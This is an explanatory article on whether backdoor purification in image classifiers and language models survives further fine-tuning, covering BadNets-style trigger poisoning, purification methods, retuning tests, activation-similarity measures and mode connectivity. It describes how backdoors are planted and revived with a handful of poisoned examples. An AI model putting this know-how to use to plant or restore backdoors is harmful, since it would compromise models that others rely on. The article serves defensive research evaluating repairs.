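# Post-purification robustness: whether safety tuning lasts when a model is fine-tuned again

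## Compromised models, purification, and what "close" means

Post-purification robustness is how well a repaired neural network stays repaired when someone trains it further. Usually, the model has learned a harmful behaviour, often because an attacker tampered with its training data, and a defender tunes it until tests no longer show the behaviour. Researchers call this step purification. Passing the tests does not show whether the tuning removed what the model had learned or only moved the model to nearby parameter values from which further training soon brings the behaviour back. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, checked this in image classifiers and found that the standard repairs wore off after brief retraining. The safety training of language models has a related weakness.

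### Weights and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights. Once the network's layout is fixed, the weights determine everything it computes. A small image classifier has around ten million weights, and a large language model has billions. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "weight space" to mean the set of all possible weight values. Each possible model with a given layout is one point in that space, which has as many dimensions as the model has weights.

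Training is movement through this space, usually from a random starting point. At each step the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a single number for how wrong the outputs are, the loss. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight went up or down slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

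where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size.

Fine-tuning is training that starts from a model that already works, and it is usually short. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained their image classifiers for 300 passes through the data, while most of their later fine-tuning runs took ten passes, at a tenth of the original step size.

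Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. The model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536. People often share the adapter as a separate file, which anyone with the base model can add or remove. Adding an adapter still moves the model in weight space, but only in a restricted set of directions.

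### A backdoor in a stop sign

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first such attack, in *BadNets*.

Gu and colleagues worked with a detector for American traffic signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the square onto stop signs in training pictures, relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and trained the detector on them together with the ordinary pictures. Then they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

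The attack requires no change to the network's architecture. Doctored pictures count toward the loss like any others, so the network reduces its loss by learning to classify signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues also trained a related detector to assign random incorrect labels to signs with the trigger, and found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Later attackers made their triggers harder to spot. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that blend a barely visible pattern into the image, and others that generate a different trigger for every image.

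Researchers describe such a model by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it classifies correctly, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's output. (For language models, they use "attack success rate" more loosely, for the share of harmful requests the model fulfils.) The yellow-square detector had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and it classified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits. A buyer who tested it only on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to reject it. The compromised classifiers that Min and colleagues studied are more extreme. In one set-up, with small images and 5% of the training set poisoned, clean accuracy averaged 94.6% and attack success 99.1% over four kinds of attack.

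### Purification and its control

In most of these studies, the defender has the compromised model's weights and a small set of clean examples, but does not know the trigger or the attacker's target class. Wei and colleagues use a clean set 5% the size of the original training set, which is too small to train a new model from scratch. The defender tries to lower the attack success rate while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high.

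The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on the clean examples, hoping it will forget a rule that those examples never use. Feature shift tuning (FST) refines this approach. In pruning, the defender looks for neurons that behave suspiciously and switches them off, as in adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). In trigger reconstruction, which includes BTI-DBF, the defender searches for a pattern that sets off the backdoor, adds an approximation of it to clean images, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats adversarial training as a separate family, in which the defender trains the model against whatever small change to the image does the most harm, without needing to recover the trigger itself. Wei and colleagues observe that pruning-style methods make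 limited changes to the weights, while fine-tuning makes larger ones and depends more on the quality of the clean examples.

Experiments on whether backdoor removal lasts compare three models. The compromised model has learned the backdoor. The purified model is the compromised model after the defender has tried to remove the backdoor. The clean model has the same architecture as the compromised model and was trained the same way, but on unpoisoned data.

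The clean model serves as the control. Any network will pick up a backdoor if someone trains it on enough doctored pictures, so a high attack success rate after further training proves little by itself. It is more telling if a purified model reaches that rate sooner than a model that never had the backdoor. Siddiqui and colleagues apply the same standard to unlearning, a related problem in which a developer wants a model to forget particular training examples. They require that accuracy on the forgotten examples rise no higher after further fine-tuning than it does in a model retrained from scratch without them. They chose small image classifiers partly because training that control was feasible. Retraining a large language model usually takes too much compute, and it is often unclear which training examples to leave out.

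Zhu and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal definition. Removal is complete when

$$f_{\text{purified}}(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

for all the clean inputs and all the triggered ones. This is demanding, and a defender outside the laboratory cannot check it, since that defender has neither the clean model nor the trigger. It is also a condition on present outputs only. It puts no limit on how fast the purified model changes once someone starts training it again.

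### Who trains the model next

An attacker who holds the weights is the most obvious person to revive a backdoor after purification. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a short fine-tuning run on a few triggered examples with the attacker's labels may be enough to bring the backdoor back. This attacker knows exactly what behavior to restore and can choose the data, the step size and the length of the run.

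Zhu and colleagues describe a common case in which a company with no harmful intent downloads a ready-made model from a public site such as Hugging Face, purifies it as a precaution, and then fine-tunes it for its own task. Gu and colleagues tried an early version of this, without the purification. They retrained a compromised detector of American traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, whereas a detector built from a clean American model dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. They retrained only the last few layers, so the result shows little about fine-tuning that changes every weight. Siddiqui and colleagues did change every weight, in models that had unlearned a set of unusual images. With several unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the remaining images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones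 from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained control's accuracy did not change.

Developers also continue to train their own models. NIST gives the example of attack detectors in industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift. An attacker who can influence those signals may be able to poison the next round of training. A developer who keeps training a model may reintroduce a harmful behaviour without knowing the model ever had it.

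### Three senses of "close"

The suspicion about purified models is that they remain close to the compromised model they came from. Researchers have measured closeness in three ways.

**Distance between weights.** This is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to millions of dimensions: take the difference in each weight, square it, add up the squares and take the root,

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{purified}} - \theta_{\text{compromised}} \rVert_2 .$$

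Distance in weight space takes little compute to calculate and needs no trigger or further training, but it doesn't measure what the weights do. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives a simple example in which swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes.

**A short way back along a path.** Mix the two models weight by weight,

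$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{compromised}} + t\,\theta_{\text{purified}},$$

and test the mixture at values of $t$ between 0 and 1. This traces the straight line in weight space from the compromised model to the purified one. If a small step back from $t = 1$ already brings the attack success rate up, the purified model is close in this sense, however many units of distance the whole line covers. The answer depends on the choice of path. In experiments on unlearning, *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that two methods gave pairs of models with a smooth curved path between them but no smooth straight one.

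**Few training steps to relapse.** The experimenter fine-tunes the purified model and counts the updates until the behaviour returns. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines this count as the first step at which the loss on the attacker's data falls below a chosen threshold, for a stated optimiser, step size and set of trainable weights. Another measure is the number of poisoned examples used in fine-tuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested between 10 and 500 examples, and models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50.

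A defender mostly cares about the number of steps, since it measures relapse directly. The other two measures would be useful mainly for explaining relapse, or for warning of it without running the attack. But a model that is close by one measure may not be close by the others.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested a method designed to raise the error halfway along the straight line between the original model and the unlearned one. It produced a higher barrier than the other methods, but the distance between the two models stayed fairly small. Models that have moved about the same distance can also relapse by different amounts. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to the same small language model, which moved it by 0.748 and 0.769 respectively. After the same kind of further fine-tuning on a mix of forgotten and retained material,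 a score for how much of the forgotten text the model could reproduce rose by 0.205 for NPO and 0.637 for RMU.

Rosati and colleagues changed a language model's relapse time without changing its behaviour. Two sets of the model's weights, known as queries and keys, affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the query weights by a number $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the model's answers unchanged (up to rounding), but it changes how gradient descent moves the weights. Translated back to the original scale, each plain gradient update to the query weights is $1/\alpha^2$ times its former size, and each update to the key weights is $\alpha^2$ times. With $\alpha = 1/24$, a model of 6.9 billion weights needed a median of 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions it was training on. This result comes from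 three runs with one simple optimiser, and an attacker who knew about the rescaling could undo it in a single pass over the weights. It nevertheless shows that a count of steps to relapse holds only for the optimiser, step size and weight scaling used to measure it.

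## Testing a purified model by fine-tuning it again

The time to relapse depends on the training recipe, so a test of lasting removal has to keep the recipe constant and include a control. Min and colleagues gave each purified model a short round of training on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label, and measured the attack success rate before and after. As controls, they put a clean model and an exactly purified model through the same round. They call the procedure the Retuning Attack, though it serves mainly as a test.

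### The procedure

Min and colleagues first trained compromised models on three standard collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 categories), CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories). On CIFAR-10, they trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) for 100 passes through the data. On the other two collections, they trained a ResNet-18 for ten passes, starting from a version pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They poisoned 5% of the training images by default, and 1% or 10% in some CIFAR-10 runs.

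Each compromised model carried one of four backdoors:

- BadNets, whose trigger is a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the lower right corner.
- Blended, which mixes faint random noise into the whole picture.
- SSBA, which gives every image its own nearly invisible trigger.
- LC, short for label-consistent, which puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's target class, so that no training label is wrong. (It did not take reliably on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and Min and colleagues left it out there.)

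They then purified the models with five existing methods. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger. FST fine-tunes on clean images while pushing the weights of the final layer away from their compromised values. FT-SAM also fine-tunes, but favours weights whose neighbours in weight space also have low loss. I-BAU is a form of adversarial training.

For comparison, they added exact purification, in which the defender puts the attacker's real trigger on 10% of the clean tuning images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes for 20 passes. This is an ideal case, because a real defender would rarely know the trigger.

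On CIFAR-10, the retuning makes five passes over 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set. The network therefore processes 5,000 images, against five million during its original training. Tiny-ImageNet has a larger training set, so 2% comes to 2,000 images. Almost all of the retuning images are clean, which keeps ordinary accuracy from falling. On CIFAR-10, the number of poisoned ones depends on the backdoor: ten for SSBA, five for BadNets, two for LC and one for Blended. Planting the backdoor at the 5% rate took 2,500 poisoned images, so the test uses at most 0.4% of that number. Min and colleagues describe this share as under 1% throughout, but on CIFAR-100 the 35 SSBA images come to 1.4%.

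### Which repairs relapsed

The table gives attack success rates in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned.

| Model | Before retuning, average | After: BadNets | After: Blended | After: SSBA | After: LC | After, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
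| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 92.1 |

Before retuning, a defender could hardly have told these models apart from a clean one. FST had an average attack success rate of 0.66%, compared with 0.72% for the clean model. After retuning, the same models gave the attacker's output for most triggered images. The Blended column is the most striking because the retuning set contained only one poisoned image. Five passes over that image raised the FST model's attack success rate from 0.81% to 99.87%, and the clean model's from 0.90% to 8.12%. Exact purification's average rate rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

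The relapse would also be hard to notice by checking accuracy on ordinary images. The FST model scored 93.89% on them before retuning with BadNets images and 93.92% after.

Min and colleagues report an average recovery across their main settings of about 82 percentage points for ANP and 85 for FST, two of the best defences by the usual measure. Combining defences didn't help. Models they repaired with both reconstructed triggers and FT-SAM went back to between 92% and 100%.

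The results vary more than the paper's summary that every method quickly relapses. On ResNet-50, the I-BAU model rose only to 17.9% for BadNets, and on DenseNet-161, the FT-SAM model rose only to 12.2% for LC. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training set instead of 5%, the ANP model ended at only 0.82% for Blended, below the clean model's 2.77%. These are exceptions among many results. Across all settings, no clean model exceeded 8.2% and no exactly purified model exceeded 6.3%.

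### Why the controls matter

Min and colleagues justify the test by saying that a clean model cannot learn the backdoor from so little data, but this holds only for the amount they chose. They note in their appendix that using ten BadNets images on CIFAR-10 instead of five would significantly raise a clean model's attack success rate, and that they kept the numbers low partly for this reason. In one study of low-rank adapters, even the base model learned the backdoor by the second epoch (pass through the data), so a test that strong cannot distinguish a bad repair from a good one.

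At the strength Min and colleagues chose, fine-tuning on five BadNets images raised the attack success rate to 100% in the purified models but left it at 0.2% in the clean model. The most natural explanation for the difference is that the purified models still contained part of the backdoor.

The test measures each model at only one amount of poisoned data, so it doesn't really show how big the head start is. A better measurement would be the number of poisoned images each model needs to reach, say, 50%. For BadNets, the gap at five images is as large as it could be, but the attack starts to work on the clean model at around ten. The head start may therefore be only a handful of images.

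Exact purification is evidence that a network that has once learned a backdoor can be repaired so that it doesn't relearn it quickly, a question the clean model leaves open. It started from the same compromised weights as the other repairs and fine-tuned for 20 passes, as FT-SAM and I-BAU did, but it ended up about as resistant as the clean model. The main difference is that its training images carried the real trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a lasting repair from a compromised model, at least in these settings, though the existing methods do not. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to where each purified model lies on the straight path back to the compromised one.

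However, exact purification differs slightly from never having learned the backdoor, because the exactly purified model was trained to give correct answers to triggered images, while the clean model's training included no such images. This may be why the purified model did slightly better than the clean model on Blended (4.9% against 8.1%).

Purification also doesn't always last. In a 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues ran a version of the same test on ten backdoors. Their idealised purification, which likewise uses the real trigger with correct labels, averaged 10.0% after retuning, but the figure was 26.1% for one backdoor with image-specific triggers and 70.8% for Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection. Their results table doesn't include a retuned clean model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the 70.8% comes from a leftover backdoor or from a trigger that any network would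 learn quickly.

Another useful control would be a clean model put through the same purification. Pruning neurons or shifting the final layer might make a network more susceptible to new triggers, even if it never had a backdoor. This seems unlikely to explain gaps of 80 or 90 points, because I-BAU, ANP and BTI-DBF work so differently, but the comparison would show whether it does.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

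Retuning gives indirect evidence of a leftover backdoor, based on how fast a model learns. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for the backdoor more directly, in the activity of the network's neurons. (This is a different Zhu from the 2026 study.) They reached a similar conclusion to Min and colleagues, who also presented at NeurIPS 2024.

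Their measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, compares three models: the compromised model $A$, the purified model $P$ and a clean model $C$. They calculate it in three steps.

1. In each layer of the compromised model, they pick out the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, using a score for how much a neuron's activity changes when the trigger appears.
2. They run triggered images through all three models and record the activity of the neurons in those positions. Then they compute how similar each model's activity is to the compromised model's, using a standard score (centred kernel alignment). The score is high when two networks agree about which images resemble each other, and it equals 1 for identical activity.
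3. They rescale the similarity so that the compromised model scores 1 and the clean model 0, and average over the $N$ layers:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{P,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

where $S^{(l)}_{P,A}$ is the similarity between the purified and the compromised model in layer $l$, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose that in some layer the clean model's similarity to the compromised model is 0.40 and the purified model's is 0.85. The layer then contributes $(0.85-0.40)/(1-0.40)=0.75$, meaning that the purified model's activity has gone only a quarter of the way from compromised to clean.

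Zhu, Liang and Wu applied this to seven backdoors and six defences, including I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST. They found that the coefficient stayed high in models whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. FST's average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 2.4%, but its coefficient was notably high. They suggest that FST mainly resets the last layers, which disconnects the backdoor's activity from the output without stopping it. The coefficients were lower for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU (an adversarial-training method), perhaps because their training objectives resemble adversarial training.

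The two kinds of evidence are consistent for FST, which had the lowest average attack success rate of the five methods in the table above and one of the largest relapses.

The coefficient should be interpreted carefully, though, because a purified model is a lightly edited copy of the compromised one. Neuron 50 in a given layer probably does much the same thing in both, which isn't true of a separately trained clean model. The purified model may therefore score as more similar to the compromised one partly because it began as a copy, whether or not the backdoor is still there. An exactly purified model would make a good check, since it also began as a copy and mostly survives retuning.

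Zhu and colleagues (2026) report both the coefficient and the retuning results, which don't always agree. They used only the last ten convolutional layers and rescaled the coefficient so that a clean model would score about 0.12 and a compromised one about 0.88. On BadNets, three defences had almost the same low coefficient: 0.150 for their proposed method, 0.164 for BTI-DBF and 0.173 for SAU. After retuning, the attack success rates were 3.6%, 88.6% and 96.9% respectively. ANP had a high coefficient, 0.617, but a success rate of only 3.6%. The coefficients and success rates may come from separate purification runs, but the runs would have to vary a lot to produce this pattern. A low coefficient doesn't seem to guarantee that a repair will last.

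The ANP result also conflicts with the 100% that Min and colleagues found for the same defence, backdoor and type of network. Heavier pruning in the 2026 study might explain the difference, since ANP lowered the model's clean accuracy by almost four points there, compared with 0.3 points in the earlier study.

### If the attacker can retrain the model anyway

An attacker who can retrain a purified model could plant a new backdoor, so it may seem unimportant that the old one comes back easily. Min and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the test requires changing the model's weights, which they consider impractical for a real attacker.

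The objection looks largely right when the attacker holds the weights and has plenty of poisoned data. If about ten BadNets images are enough to start corrupting a clean model, then even a perfect repair would only make this attacker use a few more images.

One reply is that the test doesn't need a realistic attacker because its purpose is to measure whether purification removed the backdoor. A researcher can fine-tune a model again to find this out even if no attacker ever would. The 2026 study takes this approach. It assumes an attacker with no access to the weights and uses further fine-tuning only to check how thorough a repair was.

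Another reply concerns people who can influence the training data without controlling it. An attacker who slips a few images into a user's fine-tuning data is close to what the test simulates, with between one and ten poisoned images in a thousand. A clean model mostly withstands that amount, and most of the purified models did not. So the head start matters most when the attacker has a small budget. (The retuning sets always contained some poisoned images, so these results don't show that a backdoor returns when a user fine-tunes on clean data alone.)

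Min and colleagues have revived dormant backdoors without changing the purified model's weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu have done so too, but in their experiments clean models were also partly vulnerable.

### Which later papers retrain the models they repair

Some papers proposing new defences have used the test. Zhu and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare their method with existing ones on CIFAR-10. Averaged over ten backdoors, the attack success rate after retuning was 51.4% for ANP, 53.0% for RNP (another pruning method), 68.3% for BTI-DBF and 77.7% for SAU. The comparison also included Path-Aware Minimization, which Min and colleagues designed to pass the test. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested CleanCLIP, a defence made for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. Retuning the repaired model raised the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor back to 42.7%.

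These averages broadly support the original finding, but the retuning method may not be the same. Zhu and colleagues give the clean part of their retuning set as 0.02% of the training data, while Min and colleagues used 2%. On CIFAR-10 that would be ten clean images instead of about a thousand, so poisoned images would make up a far larger share of the retuning set. The 0.02% figure could be a misprint. If it isn't, Zhu and colleagues' test is considerably harsher, and the missing clean model matters more.

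*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* extends the idea to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that produces text about images, and varies the number of poisoned examples, which gives a curve instead of a single point. The curve for the proposed defence, OrthoPurify, rises substantially more slowly than those for two pruning methods and the unrepaired model. The paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To support that conclusion, OrthoPurify's curve would have to match a clean model's, but the comparison doesn't include a clean model.

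Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, still use the first attack success rate to measure how well a repair suppresses the attack, although they cite both NeurIPS papers as evidence that a low rate can mislead. They focus on damage to ordinary accuracy. In one of their examples, a repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and slightly raised overall accuracy, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. Reporting only attack success rate and overall accuracy can therefore miss damage to individual classes as well as relapse.

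In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) tested a new pruning method in 288 combinations of backdoor, network, dataset and poisoning rate. Their main results use only the attack success rate measured right after purification, which had a median of 4.2% when the defender had 100 clean images per class. They did not retune the models, but an appendix tests whether the backdoor can be revived without changing the weights. On ten traffic-sign models, the attack success rate in that test averaged about 60% for their method, 61% for FT-SAM and 40% for SAU, with no clean model for comparison.

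## The straight path between the compromised and the purified model

Min and colleagues wanted to find out why exact purification withstands retuning when the ordinary methods mostly don't. They mixed each purified model with the compromised model it came from and measured how much of the compromised model they could add before the backdoor worked again. They borrowed this method from research on whether separate training runs end up in the same region of weight space.

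### Measuring error along a line

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a network, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and then mixed the finished copies weight by weight. If the two sets of weights are $W_0$ and $W_1$, and $E(W)$ is the test error of a network with weights $W$, the error along the line is

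$$E_t = E\big((1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each value of $t$ gives a complete network that can classify images. It may classify them badly even if both endpoints are good, because a network's output doesn't depend on its weights in a simple additive way. The height of the barrier between the two networks is the worst error on the line minus the average error of the endpoints:

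$$\max_t E_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_0) + E(W_1)\big).$$

Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced values of $t$ and counted an increase in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier. Two networks with no barrier on the straight line between them are "linearly mode connected", where a mode is a low-error solution.

When two copies of a network were made before any training and then trained separately, the error midway along the straight line between them usually rose to the level of random guessing. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, copying the network after 3% of training was enough to avoid this barrier.

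Fine-tuning starts much later than that, so one would expect fine-tuned models to be connected too. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports this for image classifiers. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned pairs of models from the same pretrained weights, on photographs, sketches or chest X-rays, and generally found no barrier between the two models in a pair. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights.

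Neyshabur and colleagues also defined "basin" more strictly than usual, as a convex region where error is nearly constant and just outside which it rises. Because the region is convex, the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They required straight lines because earlier work had found curved low-error paths between any two solutions, so allowing curves would put every solution in one large basin.

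### From the compromised model to the purified one

In Min and colleagues' version, $W_0$ is the compromised model and $W_1$ is the purified one. They test the mixtures on triggered images and plot the backdoor error, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, so a high error is good for the defender. The curve starts near zero at the compromised model and ends near 100% at the purified one.

They report a large error barrier between every purified model and the compromised model, and conclude that the purified models lie in a different basin from the compromised one. They also measured backdoor error along straight lines from the ordinarily purified models to the exactly purified one. It stayed high along the whole of each line, so they conclude that all the purified models lie in a single basin.

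What separates exact purification from the rest is how far back toward the compromised model its safety extends. With the ordinary methods, the attack success rate is already above 20% once $t$ falls below 0.5, where the compromised model makes up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification it stays at or below 2% until $t$ is under 0.2, where the compromised model makes up more than 80%. (These figures are averages over the different backdoors, so 20% could mean a partial return of all of them or a nearly full return of one.)

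Min and colleagues conclude that the ordinary methods stop too early, at a solution that tests as safe but is still close to the compromised model along this path. "Close" can't mean "in the same basin", because the BTI-DBF model and the exactly purified model share a basin, yet only the BTI-DBF model relapsed.

I think the basin findings themselves carry less information than they seem to, because they follow almost automatically from successful purification.

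If a compromised model has a backdoor error of 1% and a purified one has 99%, their average is 50%. By Frankle and colleagues' formula, the barrier between them is then at least 49 points high, even if the error climbs smoothly from one end to the other. Between two purified models, the error has no room to rise because both ends are already near 100%. The informative part of that result is that the error doesn't dip, which means the backdoor doesn't reappear between the two models.

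The size of the barrier also depends on the test images. When Min and colleagues repeated the measurement with clean images, they found almost no barrier between the compromised and purified models. The two models are therefore in "different basins" only when the measure is backdoor error. Under the usual measure, ordinary test error, purification leaves a model in the basin where it started, as Neyshabur and colleagues' results would suggest.

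### An example with one weight

Two models can share a basin and still differ in how close they are to relapse. As a made-up example that isn't from these papers, suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and a backdoor that fires whenever $w$ is above 0. The compromised model has $w = 6$. One defender tunes it to $w = -3$ and another to $w = -24$. Both tuned models pass every test, and no value between $-3$ and $-24$ fires the backdoor, but the first model is closer to the threshold at 0.

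Mixing the first model with the compromised one gives

$$w(t) = 6(1-t) - 3t = 6 - 9t,$$

which is above 0 when $t$ is below 0.67. The second gives

$$w(t) = 6(1-t) - 24t = 6 - 30t,$$

which is above 0 only when $t$ is below 0.2. If each step of retuning raises $w$ by 1, the first model reaches the edge after three steps and the second after 24.

Suppose the model also has a second weight, unrelated to the backdoor. If a defender moves it by 100 while taking $w$ from 6 to $-3$, the purified model is about 100 away from the compromised one, but the backdoor still returns at $t = 0.67$.

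Something similar happens in real networks. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the weights of a compromised CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 21%, but the backdoor still worked on 97% of images containing the trigger.

The example is much simpler than a real network, where attack success rises gradually along the line. The example also has only one way back to the backdoor, while a network with millions of weights has many.

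### Whether connected models work the same way

If error stays low along the straight line between two models' weights, the models might also make their predictions in the same way. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, using a cue that resembles a backdoor trigger. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, and its position indicated the correct label. A network trained on these images can predict the label from the box and largely ignore the rest of the picture.

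Two models are mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. For example, a model that relies on the box does badly when the box moves to a random position, but a model that relies on the picture doesn't.

Their main conjecture is that two models with a barrier on the straight line between them must be mechanistically dissimilar, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons. They prove it only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and support it with experiments on larger networks. Dissimilar models don't always have a barrier between them, however. In a purely linear model, for example, any two solutions can be mixed without a barrier, whatever features they use.

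In the experiments closest to purification, networks that relied on a box in the image were fine-tuned on images without boxes. At small and medium step sizes, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original along the straight path and kept relying on the box. A large step size produced a barrier between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box, but when there were only a few clean images, its ordinary accuracy also fell.

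Lubana and colleagues then designed connectivity-based fine-tuning, which creates a barrier on purpose. One term in its loss raises the error at points on the line back to the original model, up to a set limit. Another makes the network's internal features more similar for images with and without the box. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 trained with the box in 60% of its images, after fine-tuning with 2,500 clean images.

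| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random position | Picture swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium step size | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Connectivity-based, without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

In the first row, the ordinarily fine-tuned network classified 75.7% of clean images correctly, but when the picture and the box indicated different classes, it usually predicted the box's class. A test on clean images alone can therefore be misleading. Connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced the rate of these predictions to about chance with little loss of accuracy. The barrier term seems to account for part of the improvement, since the network still depended somewhat on the box without it. However, the method needs images that contain the cue, and a defender facing an unknown trigger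 has none.

Language models provide some support. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of BERT, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the copies fell into two clusters with barriers between them. Models in one cluster tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words, so they could confuse "the dog scared the cat" with "the cat scared the dog", while models in the other were more sensitive to sentence structure. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so a shared starting point doesn't always keep fine-tuned models in one basin, although it did for Neyshabur and colleagues' image classifiers.

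For backdoors, this work makes it plausible that purification leaves many of the compromised model's mechanisms in place, since the two models remain connected on clean images. It can't establish this, because connected models may still work differently. Lubana and colleagues also define similarity only by how a model responds to changed inputs. Neither an ordinarily purified model nor an exactly purified one responds to the trigger, so they would count as alike in this respect, although only the ordinarily purified model relapses.

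### Limits of the straight line

What a value of $t$ means depends on the path, which need not be straight. Zhao and colleagues took two compromised CIFAR-10 models, each with an attack success rate of at least 98%, and used clean images to train a curved path between them. Most models on the curve had an attack success rate near zero. With 2,500 clean images, the model at $t = 0.1$ had an attack success rate of 1.1% and classified 88% of ordinary images correctly. The backdoor was thus suppressed only a tenth of the way along this curve, whereas on Min and colleagues' straight lines the ordinary repairs were already failing at the halfway point.

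On the straight line from the purified model back to the compromised one, the point where the backdoor starts working again gives an upper limit on how far the purified model has to move before it relapses. The backdoor may return after a smaller move in another direction, so a model that looks safe along most of the line could still relapse quickly.

Fine-tuning doesn't follow the straight line between the two models. Retuning lowers the loss on a small set of images, and nothing in the procedure steers the model toward the original compromised weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't strictly follow a straight path, though they cite evidence that it looks smoother and straighter at a large scale. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) examined the lines from untrained to trained networks. Where the loss fell steadily along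 such a line, it also tended to fall steadily along lines from other, unrelated starting points. How the loss changes along a line may therefore reflect the landscape in general more than the route a particular training run took.

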